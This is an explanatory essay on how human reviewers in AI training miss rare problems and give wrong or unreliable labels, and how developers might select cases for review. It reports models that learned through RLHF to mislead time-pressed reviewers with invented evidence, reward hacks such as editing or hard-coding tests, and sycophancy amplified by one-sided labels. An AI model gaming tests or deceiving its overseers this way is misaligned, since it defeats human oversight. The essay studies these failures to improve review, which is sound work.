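At a prevalence of 1%, this reviewer would make the fewest mistakes with a threshold of about 3.3, which misses nine out of ten problems. With the threshold left at 1.0, 16% of all judgments would be wrong. Raising it to 3.3 brings that below 1%, because nearly all cases are clean and the reviewer now clears them correctly. So a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible has good reason to raise the threshold when problems are rare. But in safety work, a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. If it does 99 times as much, the two ratios in the formula cancel at 1% prevalence and the best threshold returns to 1.0.

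In a model that Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010, people searching for rare targets demand more evidence before reporting one, and also give up sooner when they have found nothing. Giving up sooner can make them miss even a problem that would have been obvious if they had looked at the right spot.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. The share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). If d′ stayed the same, participants raised their threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. The ideal reviewer in the table would raise it by 2.3.

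### From the laboratory to the clinic

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts do the same in real work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 known cases, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, at 50% prevalence.

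The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the test session. False alarms rose from 20% in normal work to 27% in the test, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six readers in the test session, and the other eight were each found by at least one.

A stricter threshold doesn't fully explain these numbers. They imply a d′ of about 1.37 in normal work and 1.79 in the test session. If d′ had stayed at 1.79, a threshold strict enough to miss 30% of cancers would have reduced false alarms to about 10%, not 20%. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly when they expected to find nothing, or the settings may have differed in some other way, since readers in the test session knew they were in a study and had no other duties. With only 50 cases of each kind, some of the difference could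 also be chance.

Across the wider literature, low prevalence shifts people's threshold for reporting a target much more reliably than it changes their ability to distinguish cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence, thresholds were stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The change in d′, which measures the ability to distinguish cases, was small (0.13) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

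The shift was much larger in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right. When problems are rare, that feedback mostly confirms there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback at the end of a block of cases had no clear effect, but that evidence came from a single publication.

Caruso and colleagues also discuss an effect opposite to the low-prevalence effect, one that would produce more false alarms rather than more misses. When people sort items into categories with fuzzy boundaries and get no feedback, they tend to widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. Someone who rarely sees a seriously rude answer, for example, might begin to mark merely curt ones as rude.

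### Giving reviewers a richer mix

If people miss problems because they expect few, a triage system can help by raising the share of problems in what they read. The hypothetical screen described earlier flagged 278 of 10,000 training episodes, including 80 of the 100 reward hacks, which raised the share from 1% to 29%.

The error rates that Evans and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of how much this could help. Reviewers who read all 10,000 episodes and missed 30% of the hacks would find 70. Reviewers who read only the 278 flagged episodes and missed 12% of the hacks there would also find about 70, with less than 3% of the reading. They would raise false alarms on 27% of the clean episodes they read, up from 20%, but they would read so few that the total would fall from 1,980 false alarms to about 53.

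The real benefit would probably differ, because the test session had a prevalence of 50%, not 29%, and used mammograms rather than training episodes. Clean episodes that reach a reviewer also look suspicious enough for the screen to have flagged them, so they are harder to clear. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expected a similar trade-off if AI removed the straightforward normal cases from radiologists' work. They expected radiologists to catch a larger share of problems, but they also expected the remaining cases to be harder and possibly more tiring.

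Triage also makes problems rarer in the remaining episodes. Of the 9,722 episodes that the screen didn't flag, only 20 (0.2%) contain hacks. Reviewers are most likely to miss problems when they are rare, so anyone who reads a sample of these episodes to check the screen may conclude that it works better than it does.

Teams can also raise the apparent prevalence by planting known problems, which some already do to measure reviewers' catch rates. Airport security software does this by inserting images of fake weapons into bag scans and telling the screener afterward. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and the T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of these Ts when 250 ordinary trials were interspersed with 50 extra ones that always contained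 a T and gave feedback. False alarms stayed very low.

In a second experiment, the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. Students looked for either a T or an O, and when every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. In a third experiment, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew people's eyes toward shapes that resembled the more common planted target, and reduced the share of targets they never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%, which may explain why the benefit was limited. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from the higher apparent prevalence, not the feedback itself.

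This is a serious limitation for finding reward hacks. A developer can plant examples of hacks it already knows, such as a model editing the tests it has to pass, but this may not make reviewers any better at noticing a kind of hack nobody has seen before.

Other experiments found that planted targets did increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), adding them raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and the researchers told participants why. To make room for the planted images, each participant read half as many ordinary images as in a standard arrangement with two readers per image. With simulated tumors, both hits and false alarms increased, with no convincing gain in d′. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict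 low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of high-prevalence trials with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

Changing what reviewers believe about their own performance has a similar effect. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, but their d′ didn't change significantly. A developer shouldn't lie to its reviewers, but it could tell them how many planted problems they missed and how serious a miss is.

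### From images to text

Reading a model's output resembles reading a mammogram in some important ways. The classic research on lapses of attention used brief signals, such as blips on a radar screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript does too. The argument about thresholds applies whenever evidence is uncertain and problems are rare, so there is good reason to expect that reviewers of text will also start to require stronger evidence before they flag a problem.

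The size of the effect is much harder to predict. An experienced radiologist gets a useful first impression of a whole mammogram in a fraction of a second, while a reader has to work through a long transcript in sequence. Stopping early may therefore cause reviewers to miss more problems in transcripts than in mammograms. Someone who expects an agent's transcript to be clean and stops halfway cannot notice a hack in the second half, however blatant it is.

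Many problems in text are also harder to define than a tumor, which is either there or not. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is evasive or overconfident. If they rarely find out whether their judgments were right, their definition of a problem might widen as clear examples become rarer, and they might flag more cases instead of fewer. The low-prevalence effect is more likely for clear-cut problems, such as a hard-coded test result.

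Rarity matters less when a reviewer chooses between two answers, since neither choice is rare. It could still lead the reviewer to miss uncommon flaws within those answers. A reviewer who has checked 200 citations and found them all genuine may not check the next one carefully, and so may prefer an answer that rests on an invented source.

The evidence on fatigue is even less certain to apply to reviewers in AI training. The breast-screening experts in England were highly trained, chose their own breaks and knew that someone could die if they missed a cancer. A contractor on a fixed quota has less control over the pace and usually less at stake. The sentiment study is closer to the contractor's work, but it can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of the other changes.

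A developer could test the low-prevalence effect directly by giving reviewers the same known hacks in two streams, one with hacks in 1% of cases and the other in 30%. The 1% stream would need 5,000 cases to include fifty hacks. Reviewing all of them once would take 83 hours if they were short answers that take a minute each, or 10,000 hours if they were agent transcripts that take two hours each.

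## Wrong labels from short time limits, hard cases and careless answers

Even a rested, alert reviewer can record a wrong label. Suppose a reviewer approves a mathematical proof that contains a false step. They may have had five minutes for a proof that takes an hour to check. They may not know enough mathematics to recognize the mistake, in which case more time wouldn't help. Or they may have skimmed the proof and clicked "correct" because the job pays the same either way. The label looks the same in every case, so a developer has to experiment to find the cause. The developer could give some reviewers more time, send some cases to specialists or pay more for correct answers, and see which change reduces the errors.

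A label can also be unreliable without being wrong. If a reviewer has no preference between two answers but the interface requires a choice, that choice will count as much in training as a real preference.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately reviewers under time pressure judged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests.

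The reading reviewers were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming reviewers were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. The gold labels for the passages came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

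Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and the other imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on only the two easiest tests to imitate the reviewers, who had written an average of just 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

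| Task and source of reward | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with invented or selectively quoted evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a reviewer wrote for it but only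 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Low effort doesn't seem to explain the errors. Programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Reading reviewers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The reading result is weak evidence about effort, since people already using all their time couldn't have spent more, but it does suggest that many of them ran out of time.

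### Whether training or the time limit was to blame

The experiment has a serious flaw in how it trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

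They then repaired one of the three setups, which used Chatbot Arena choices. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle them and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they put the shortened passages back and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

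Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't check long texts either. That is true of many reviewers, but the paper doesn't mention the shortened passages and presents the setup as ordinary training. The repaired run makes it doubtful that ordinary training would have had the same effect. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that part.

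They also didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. The study's findings about people don't depend on why the model wrote persuasive wrong answers. Reviewers given three minutes approved about two thirds of those answers.

It is less clear that hurried labels teach a model to mislead, because the time limits applied only to the people who tested the finished models. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit.

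Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with longer limits. More time might have helped, since the people who produced the gold labels had unlimited time and were able to settle on an answer. But they hadn't been shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. More time would probably be less help to a programming reviewer who doesn't know which unusual inputs to test.

The nearest evidence comes from a different task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of source material better than people in a hurry. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, while people without one scored 44%. Those with the model may have relied on it when they should have checked for themselves. Reviewers who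 read a model's argument before looking at the evidence could make the same mistake.

A developer could test whether short time limits cause wrong labels by randomly assigning reviewers three, 15 or 30 minutes per output for the same 250 outputs. Collecting one judgment per output in each group would take 200 hours. If errors kept falling up to 30 minutes, lack of time would be the main problem. If they leveled off at 15, the remaining errors would more likely come from a lack of skill or knowledge.

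### When there is no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some labels are "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion. Others reflect "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot and which therefore depend on the wording or on whatever comes to mind. Still others are artifacts of the task, such as answers from someone who misread the instructions.

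Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset in which some people unknowingly rated the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Of 44 cases where the scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended partly on content, so greetings were bound to be classed as non-attitudes.

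A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. In 281 cases, a person rated two prompts that had the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's results section, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so inconsistency didn't just add random noise. The abstract presents the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.5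 points.

The flipped verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the right answer for these prompts. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favor strict raters, whether or not they are more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering produces a better reward model. They also report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as the explanation.

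People can also change a rating because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a small exploratory study, people re-rated AI answers about 44 hours later and often changed their minds. Some had tried the advice in the meantime, for instance by running the code or cooking the recipe. Their first ratings were sincere but based on less evidence, and a reviewer who judges an answer in a minute never gets the evidence that comes from trying it.

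Unsettled preferences could also explain why reviewers disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends on the items, the annotators or the wording of the task. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, both by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better one. Two students judged each pair. Agreement between students was moderate and about the same for both tasks, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. The choices implied by students' ratings matched the same students' direct choices only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option.

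The sets of items that caused strong disagreement in the two tasks had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Items that were simply hard to judge should have caused strong disagreement in both, so Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that the design of the task matters more than the item. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with two students per item, chance largely decides which items seem disputed, and that alone would keep the overlap low. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, which leaves more room for the task format to matter. The study also compared human annotators with language models. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, but they often disagreed with people about how much better one answer was.

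Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that comparisons give better labels than ratings. *JudgmentBench* found an advantage for comparisons, at least in expert work. Experts judged answers deliberately created to differ in quality, and they recovered the intended order faster and more reliably by comparing answers than by scoring them against detailed criteria. The two results are compatible because Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement, while *JudgmentBench* measured accuracy. Comparisons may be especially useful when one answer really is better.

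People agree much less when answers differ mainly in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), in which three people judged each pair of answers, reports agreement rates of 72% for pairs that differed in length, 74% for pairs that differed in flattery or agreement with the user, and 86% for pairs that differed in vagueness. The measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so random votes would score roughly 71% to 75%.

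### Random errors fade, one-sided errors grow

Random labels and labels that always favor flattery are wrong about equally often, but they affect the model very differently. Suppose a user states a false belief, 60% of careful reviewers prefer the answer that corrects it over one that agrees, and 20% of the labels are careless. If careless reviewers choose at random, the share of labels favoring the correction falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. If they always choose the answer that agrees with the user, which is pleasant to read and needs no checking, the share falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, so most labels now favor agreeing.

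Collecting more labels corrects only for random errors. A sample of 1,000 labels almost never favors the wrong answer overall when carelessness is random, but even a sample of 10,000 practically always does when carelessness is one-sided.

Reinforcement learning then increases the difference, as in the example of the strained raters. The table shows the ideal solution for a model that corrected the user half the time before training, at two strengths of the drift penalty β.

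| Labels | Favor the correction | Score difference | Corrections after training, β = 0.1 | Corrections after training, β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20% random | 58% | 0.32 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 20% one-sided | 48% | −0.08 | 31% | 17% |

The random errors barely matter. The one-sided errors produce a model that agrees with the false belief 69% of the time, or 83% with the weaker penalty, although most careful reviewers wanted a correction. These percentages are only illustrative, because real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly and the example assumes a single score for each type of answer.

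Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. When training pressure is light, sycophancy increases if agreeable answers score higher on average than corrective ones. Under strong pressure, the average can be a poor guide, because a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores may outweigh the rest. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the model in the example had agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same labels would have raised that to about 2% with β at 0.1, not to 69%.

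The proof also covers systems that write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This selection makes sycophancy more common if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the top scores. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this shifted the models' behavior in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which error to look for and be able to detect it in an answer.

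### Questions with known answers

Careless labels are common enough to be worth checking for. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, though that figure probably includes honest disagreement. The usual check is to mix in questions with known answers, often called golden questions, and see how many a reviewer gets right.

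Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions should have answers beyond reasonable doubt and look like ordinary work. To find candidates, they suggest taking the comparisons a reward model is most confident about and having experts remove the doubtful ones. In most of the six datasets they tried, human labels matched the reward model's prediction for over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

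One study tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. Some were realistic comparisons, and others simply told the reader which option to select, a common attention check in surveys. People who got every realistic question right were more accurate on ordinary comparisons than people who missed at least one. The gap was smaller for the attention checks, so the realistic questions were better at identifying good reviewers. It is less clear whether they also made anyone work harder, because careful people would do better on both the golden questions and the ordinary comparisons anyway.

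Golden questions mainly catch carelessness. Their answers have to be obvious, so a reviewer can get them all right and still be fooled by a well-argued wrong answer. If the questions are selected with a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher, some may also reward reviewers for preferring length, unless the experts notice.

### Paying for accuracy

Developers can tie pay to golden questions, but reviewers may then do only as much as the test requires. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for answering at least 80% of the golden questions correctly. With ten questions, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time has an 82% chance of the bonus, and one who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance, so being more careful helps. With 1,000 questions, both are practically certain to pass, so the first reviewer gains nothing by being more careful. Adding questions makes the test more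 precise, but it can weaken the incentive unless the developer also raises the passing score.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a single bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, a company that checks n labels gets a worse result than it would if it observed quality perfectly. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus. Checking four times as many labels would cut the shortfall to a quarter with steadily rising pay and to a little under half with a single bonus. These results assume that reviewers know the rules and respond to them rationally.

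Pay can also distort what reviewers report. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one made with full confidence and $2 for "unsure". A reviewer with no idea would earn $5 on average by guessing confidently. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A developer that wants to know which cases are hard should avoid a scheme like this, because it pays reviewers to hide their doubts.

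### Checking for agreement

Without golden questions, a developer can have an expert label some of the same cases and count how often the reviewer agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this works poorly for preferences. They imagine a reviewer who judges a comparison carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful reviewer would choose answer A with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability q, then

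P(reviewer and expert agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When careful people are nearly evenly split, p and q are close to one half, and the formula gives almost the same result for any η. The table compares a reviewer who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of checked labels needed to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

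| Comparisons | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Labels to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear (p and q both 95%) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Close (p and q both 60%) | 52.0% | 51.6% | 170,000 |

Real datasets contain both clear and close comparisons. For three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even the best possible test of a reviewer would need 100 to 500 checked labels. If a reviewer produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo 10% to 50% of that week's work, and the developer might as well hire the expert to do the labeling.

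Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing reviewers some comparisons twice and checking whether they make the same choice. If a careful reviewer repeats their choice 95% of the time, a reviewer who is careful only 80% of the time would do so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated comparisons would be enough to tell the two apart. The method needs no expert, and legitimate differences between reviewers don't affect the result.

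However, it assumes that careful people are almost as consistent on close comparisons as on clear ones, which the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings give reason to doubt. It also assumes that careless people choose at random, but someone who always picks the longer answer, or who falls for the same false argument twice, would pass with a perfect score. Consistency also doesn't show that reviewers share the developer's criteria. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

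### What response times reveal

Response times are free to collect, and people often choose faster when they have a strong preference. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use this to train better reward models. Their method ranks each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. Ranking each person separately avoids mistaking fast reading for a strong preference.

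The method worked with simulated response times but not with real ones from MultiPref, a dataset labeled by 227 crowdworkers, where response time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and explain it, so the recorded time included much more than the choice itself.

Speed is also a poor test of effort. A reviewer who approves a 2,000-word answer after three seconds can't have read it, so requiring a minimum time will catch the most obvious carelessness. But it won't catch someone who leaves the page open while doing something else. Even the reading reviewers who used their full three minutes were wrong about half the time.

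Agreement among workers was more informative in MultiPref, where four workers judged each comparison. When Kaufmann and colleagues used this agreement in place of response time, the reward model scored 3 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a standard test, than with ordinary training. It also matched the score from ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. The workers' own ratings of their preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

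## Rules for choosing which cases people review

Most rules for choosing which cases people review use one or more of five grounds.

| Ground for review | How a developer finds such cases | What the rule tends to overlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is unsure | A reward model or AI rater gives both answers nearly the same probability | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |
| The existing label is probably wrong | A model trained on all the labels contradicts this one | Mistakes that many labels share, because the model learns them too |
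| Raters disagree | People, AI raters or several reward models give different labels | Mistakes that all of them make |
| An error would do great harm | The case involves a sensitive topic or action, such as medical advice or access to live systems | Harm in areas nobody thought to list |
| Random draw | A lottery picks the case | Rare problems, because a small sample contains few of them |

These grounds often favor different cases. If two replies to "Hello" are equally friendly, the reward model might give each a 50% chance of winning and reviewers might split evenly. A rule that looks for uncertainty or disagreement would then put the pair near the top of the queue, although the choice between them is unimportant. An AI rater might also confidently approve an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a reward model trained on that rater's labels might agree. Because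 this case shows no uncertainty or disagreement, only a rule about harmful topics or a random draw would bring it to a person.

The best rule for choosing cases also depends on how the developer will use the labels. If the labels are for correcting the cases themselves, people should first review those likely to contain harmful errors. If they are for training a model to handle similar cases, a harmless case that shows the model something new may be more useful. To measure how common errors are, the developer needs a random sample, because the error rate among suspicious cases can't be applied to the rest.

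### What a minute of review is worth

For correcting labels, a developer could combine several of these grounds in one formula. This one is only an illustration:

value per minute = [P(wrong) × P(reviewer fixes it) − P(right) × P(reviewer spoils it)] × harm ÷ minutes

P(wrong) is the probability that the existing label is wrong, and P(right) is the probability that it is right. A reviewer can fix a wrong label but can also spoil a right one by changing it. Harm is the damage a wrong label would do, on any scale that treats all cases alike. Here is how the formula ranks a doubtful everyday comparison and a severe but unlikely error:

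| | Doubtful comparison | Severe but unlikely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(wrong) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| P(reviewer fixes it) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(right) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| P(reviewer spoils it) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Harm | 1 | 20 |
| Minutes | 5 | 10 |
| Value per minute | 0.016 | 0.052 |

The severe case comes first, even though its label is far less likely to be wrong and takes twice as long to check. The harm figure is a judgment call, but it doesn't have to be exact, because the severe case stays first as long as its harm is more than about six times that of the everyday case.

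The part in square brackets is how much review changes the probability of a correct label. Review raises that probability from 60% to 68% in the doubtful comparison and from 95% to 97.6% in the severe case. Review can also lower it. If reviewers fix half of the wrong labels they see and wrongly change a fifth of the right ones, they help only when the existing label has more than a 29% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 25%, review lowers accuracy from 75% to 72.5%.

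The formula gives equal weight to making a right label wrong and leaving a wrong label in place, but in a search for reward hacks, a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss. It also leaves out how much a model can learn about other cases from a label, which is the main focus of most published selection rules.

### Disagreement among reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one of the papers that established reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes an early rule of this kind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. They fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far. To choose which clips people would compare next, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each reward model predict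 which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs for which the three predictions varied most.

Choosing pairs on which the models disagree is different from choosing pairs on which a single model is unsure. If the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the average is 50% and the variance is high. The labels so far haven't established which clip is better, so another label should help. If all three give it 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The clips may be equally good, in which case no number of labels would show that one is better.

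Despite this advantage, Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance" compared with random selection. Human error can't be the reason, because in this comparison a program supplied the labels by picking the clip with the higher true score. Perhaps the reward models disagreed most about strange clips that had little to do with the task. Three models also give only a rough estimate of variance. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and said that a system would ideally choose each question by the expected value of its answer.

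### Small differences in reward

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests a simpler signal, the reward margin, or the difference between the scores of two answers. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely training has made it. If training has made answer A eight times as likely and answer B four times as likely, the margin is proportional to ln 8 − ln 4, or about 0.7. A small margin suggests that the model hasn't yet learned to tell the two answers apart.

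For each of 20,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers, giving 28 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues trained on the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin or an arbitrary pair. The smallest margins produced the best models and the largest the worst. The same order held when they kept one pair per prompt and used margins to decide which prompts to include. The model's own ranking matched the label on only 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs, compared with 61% to 63% of the large-margin pairs, so it had plenty to learn from the small-margin pairs.

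More labels sometimes made the model worse. When Yang and colleagues added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest, performance dropped. They also found that when training ran over several rounds, spending more of the labeling budget in the early rounds worked better. Christiano and colleagues had likewise asked for fewer labels as training went on.

In these experiments, another reward model, PairRM, supplied the labels in place of human experts. PairRM labels every pair, however close, and always labels a given pair the same way, which people may not do. If careful reviewers would split 60 to 40 on a pair, a single label records the minority view 40% of the time. Choosing pairs with small margins could fill the training data with such disagreements, and an experiment with PairRM can't measure how much that would matter.

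### RLTHF, step by step

Another approach starts with cheap labels from an AI rater and uses people to repair them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works as follows:

1. An AI rater, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair of answers from a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
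3. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers. The gap is the score of the answer the AI rater chose minus the score of the one it rejected. The developer sorts all the pairs by this gap, from the largest to the most negative. A negative gap means that the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on, usually because stronger patterns in the other labels point the other way.
4. The method looks for two bends in the sorted curve. Labels above the upper bend are likely to be right. Labels below the lower bend are often wrong.
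5. The method flips the most strongly contradicted labels without asking anyone. Its cutoff is the mirror image of the upper bend. If that bend lies at a gap of +3, the method flips labels with gaps below −3.
6. People label pairs in the doubtful region, starting at the cutoff.
7. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, then repeats the process from step 3.

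To save effort, Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labeled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then labeled everything. They used two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which has about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons from 74.7%, with GPT-4o's labels alone, to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the method reaches the quality of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the work. They also trained chat and summarization models on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each trained model's answers to those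 of the model it started from.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

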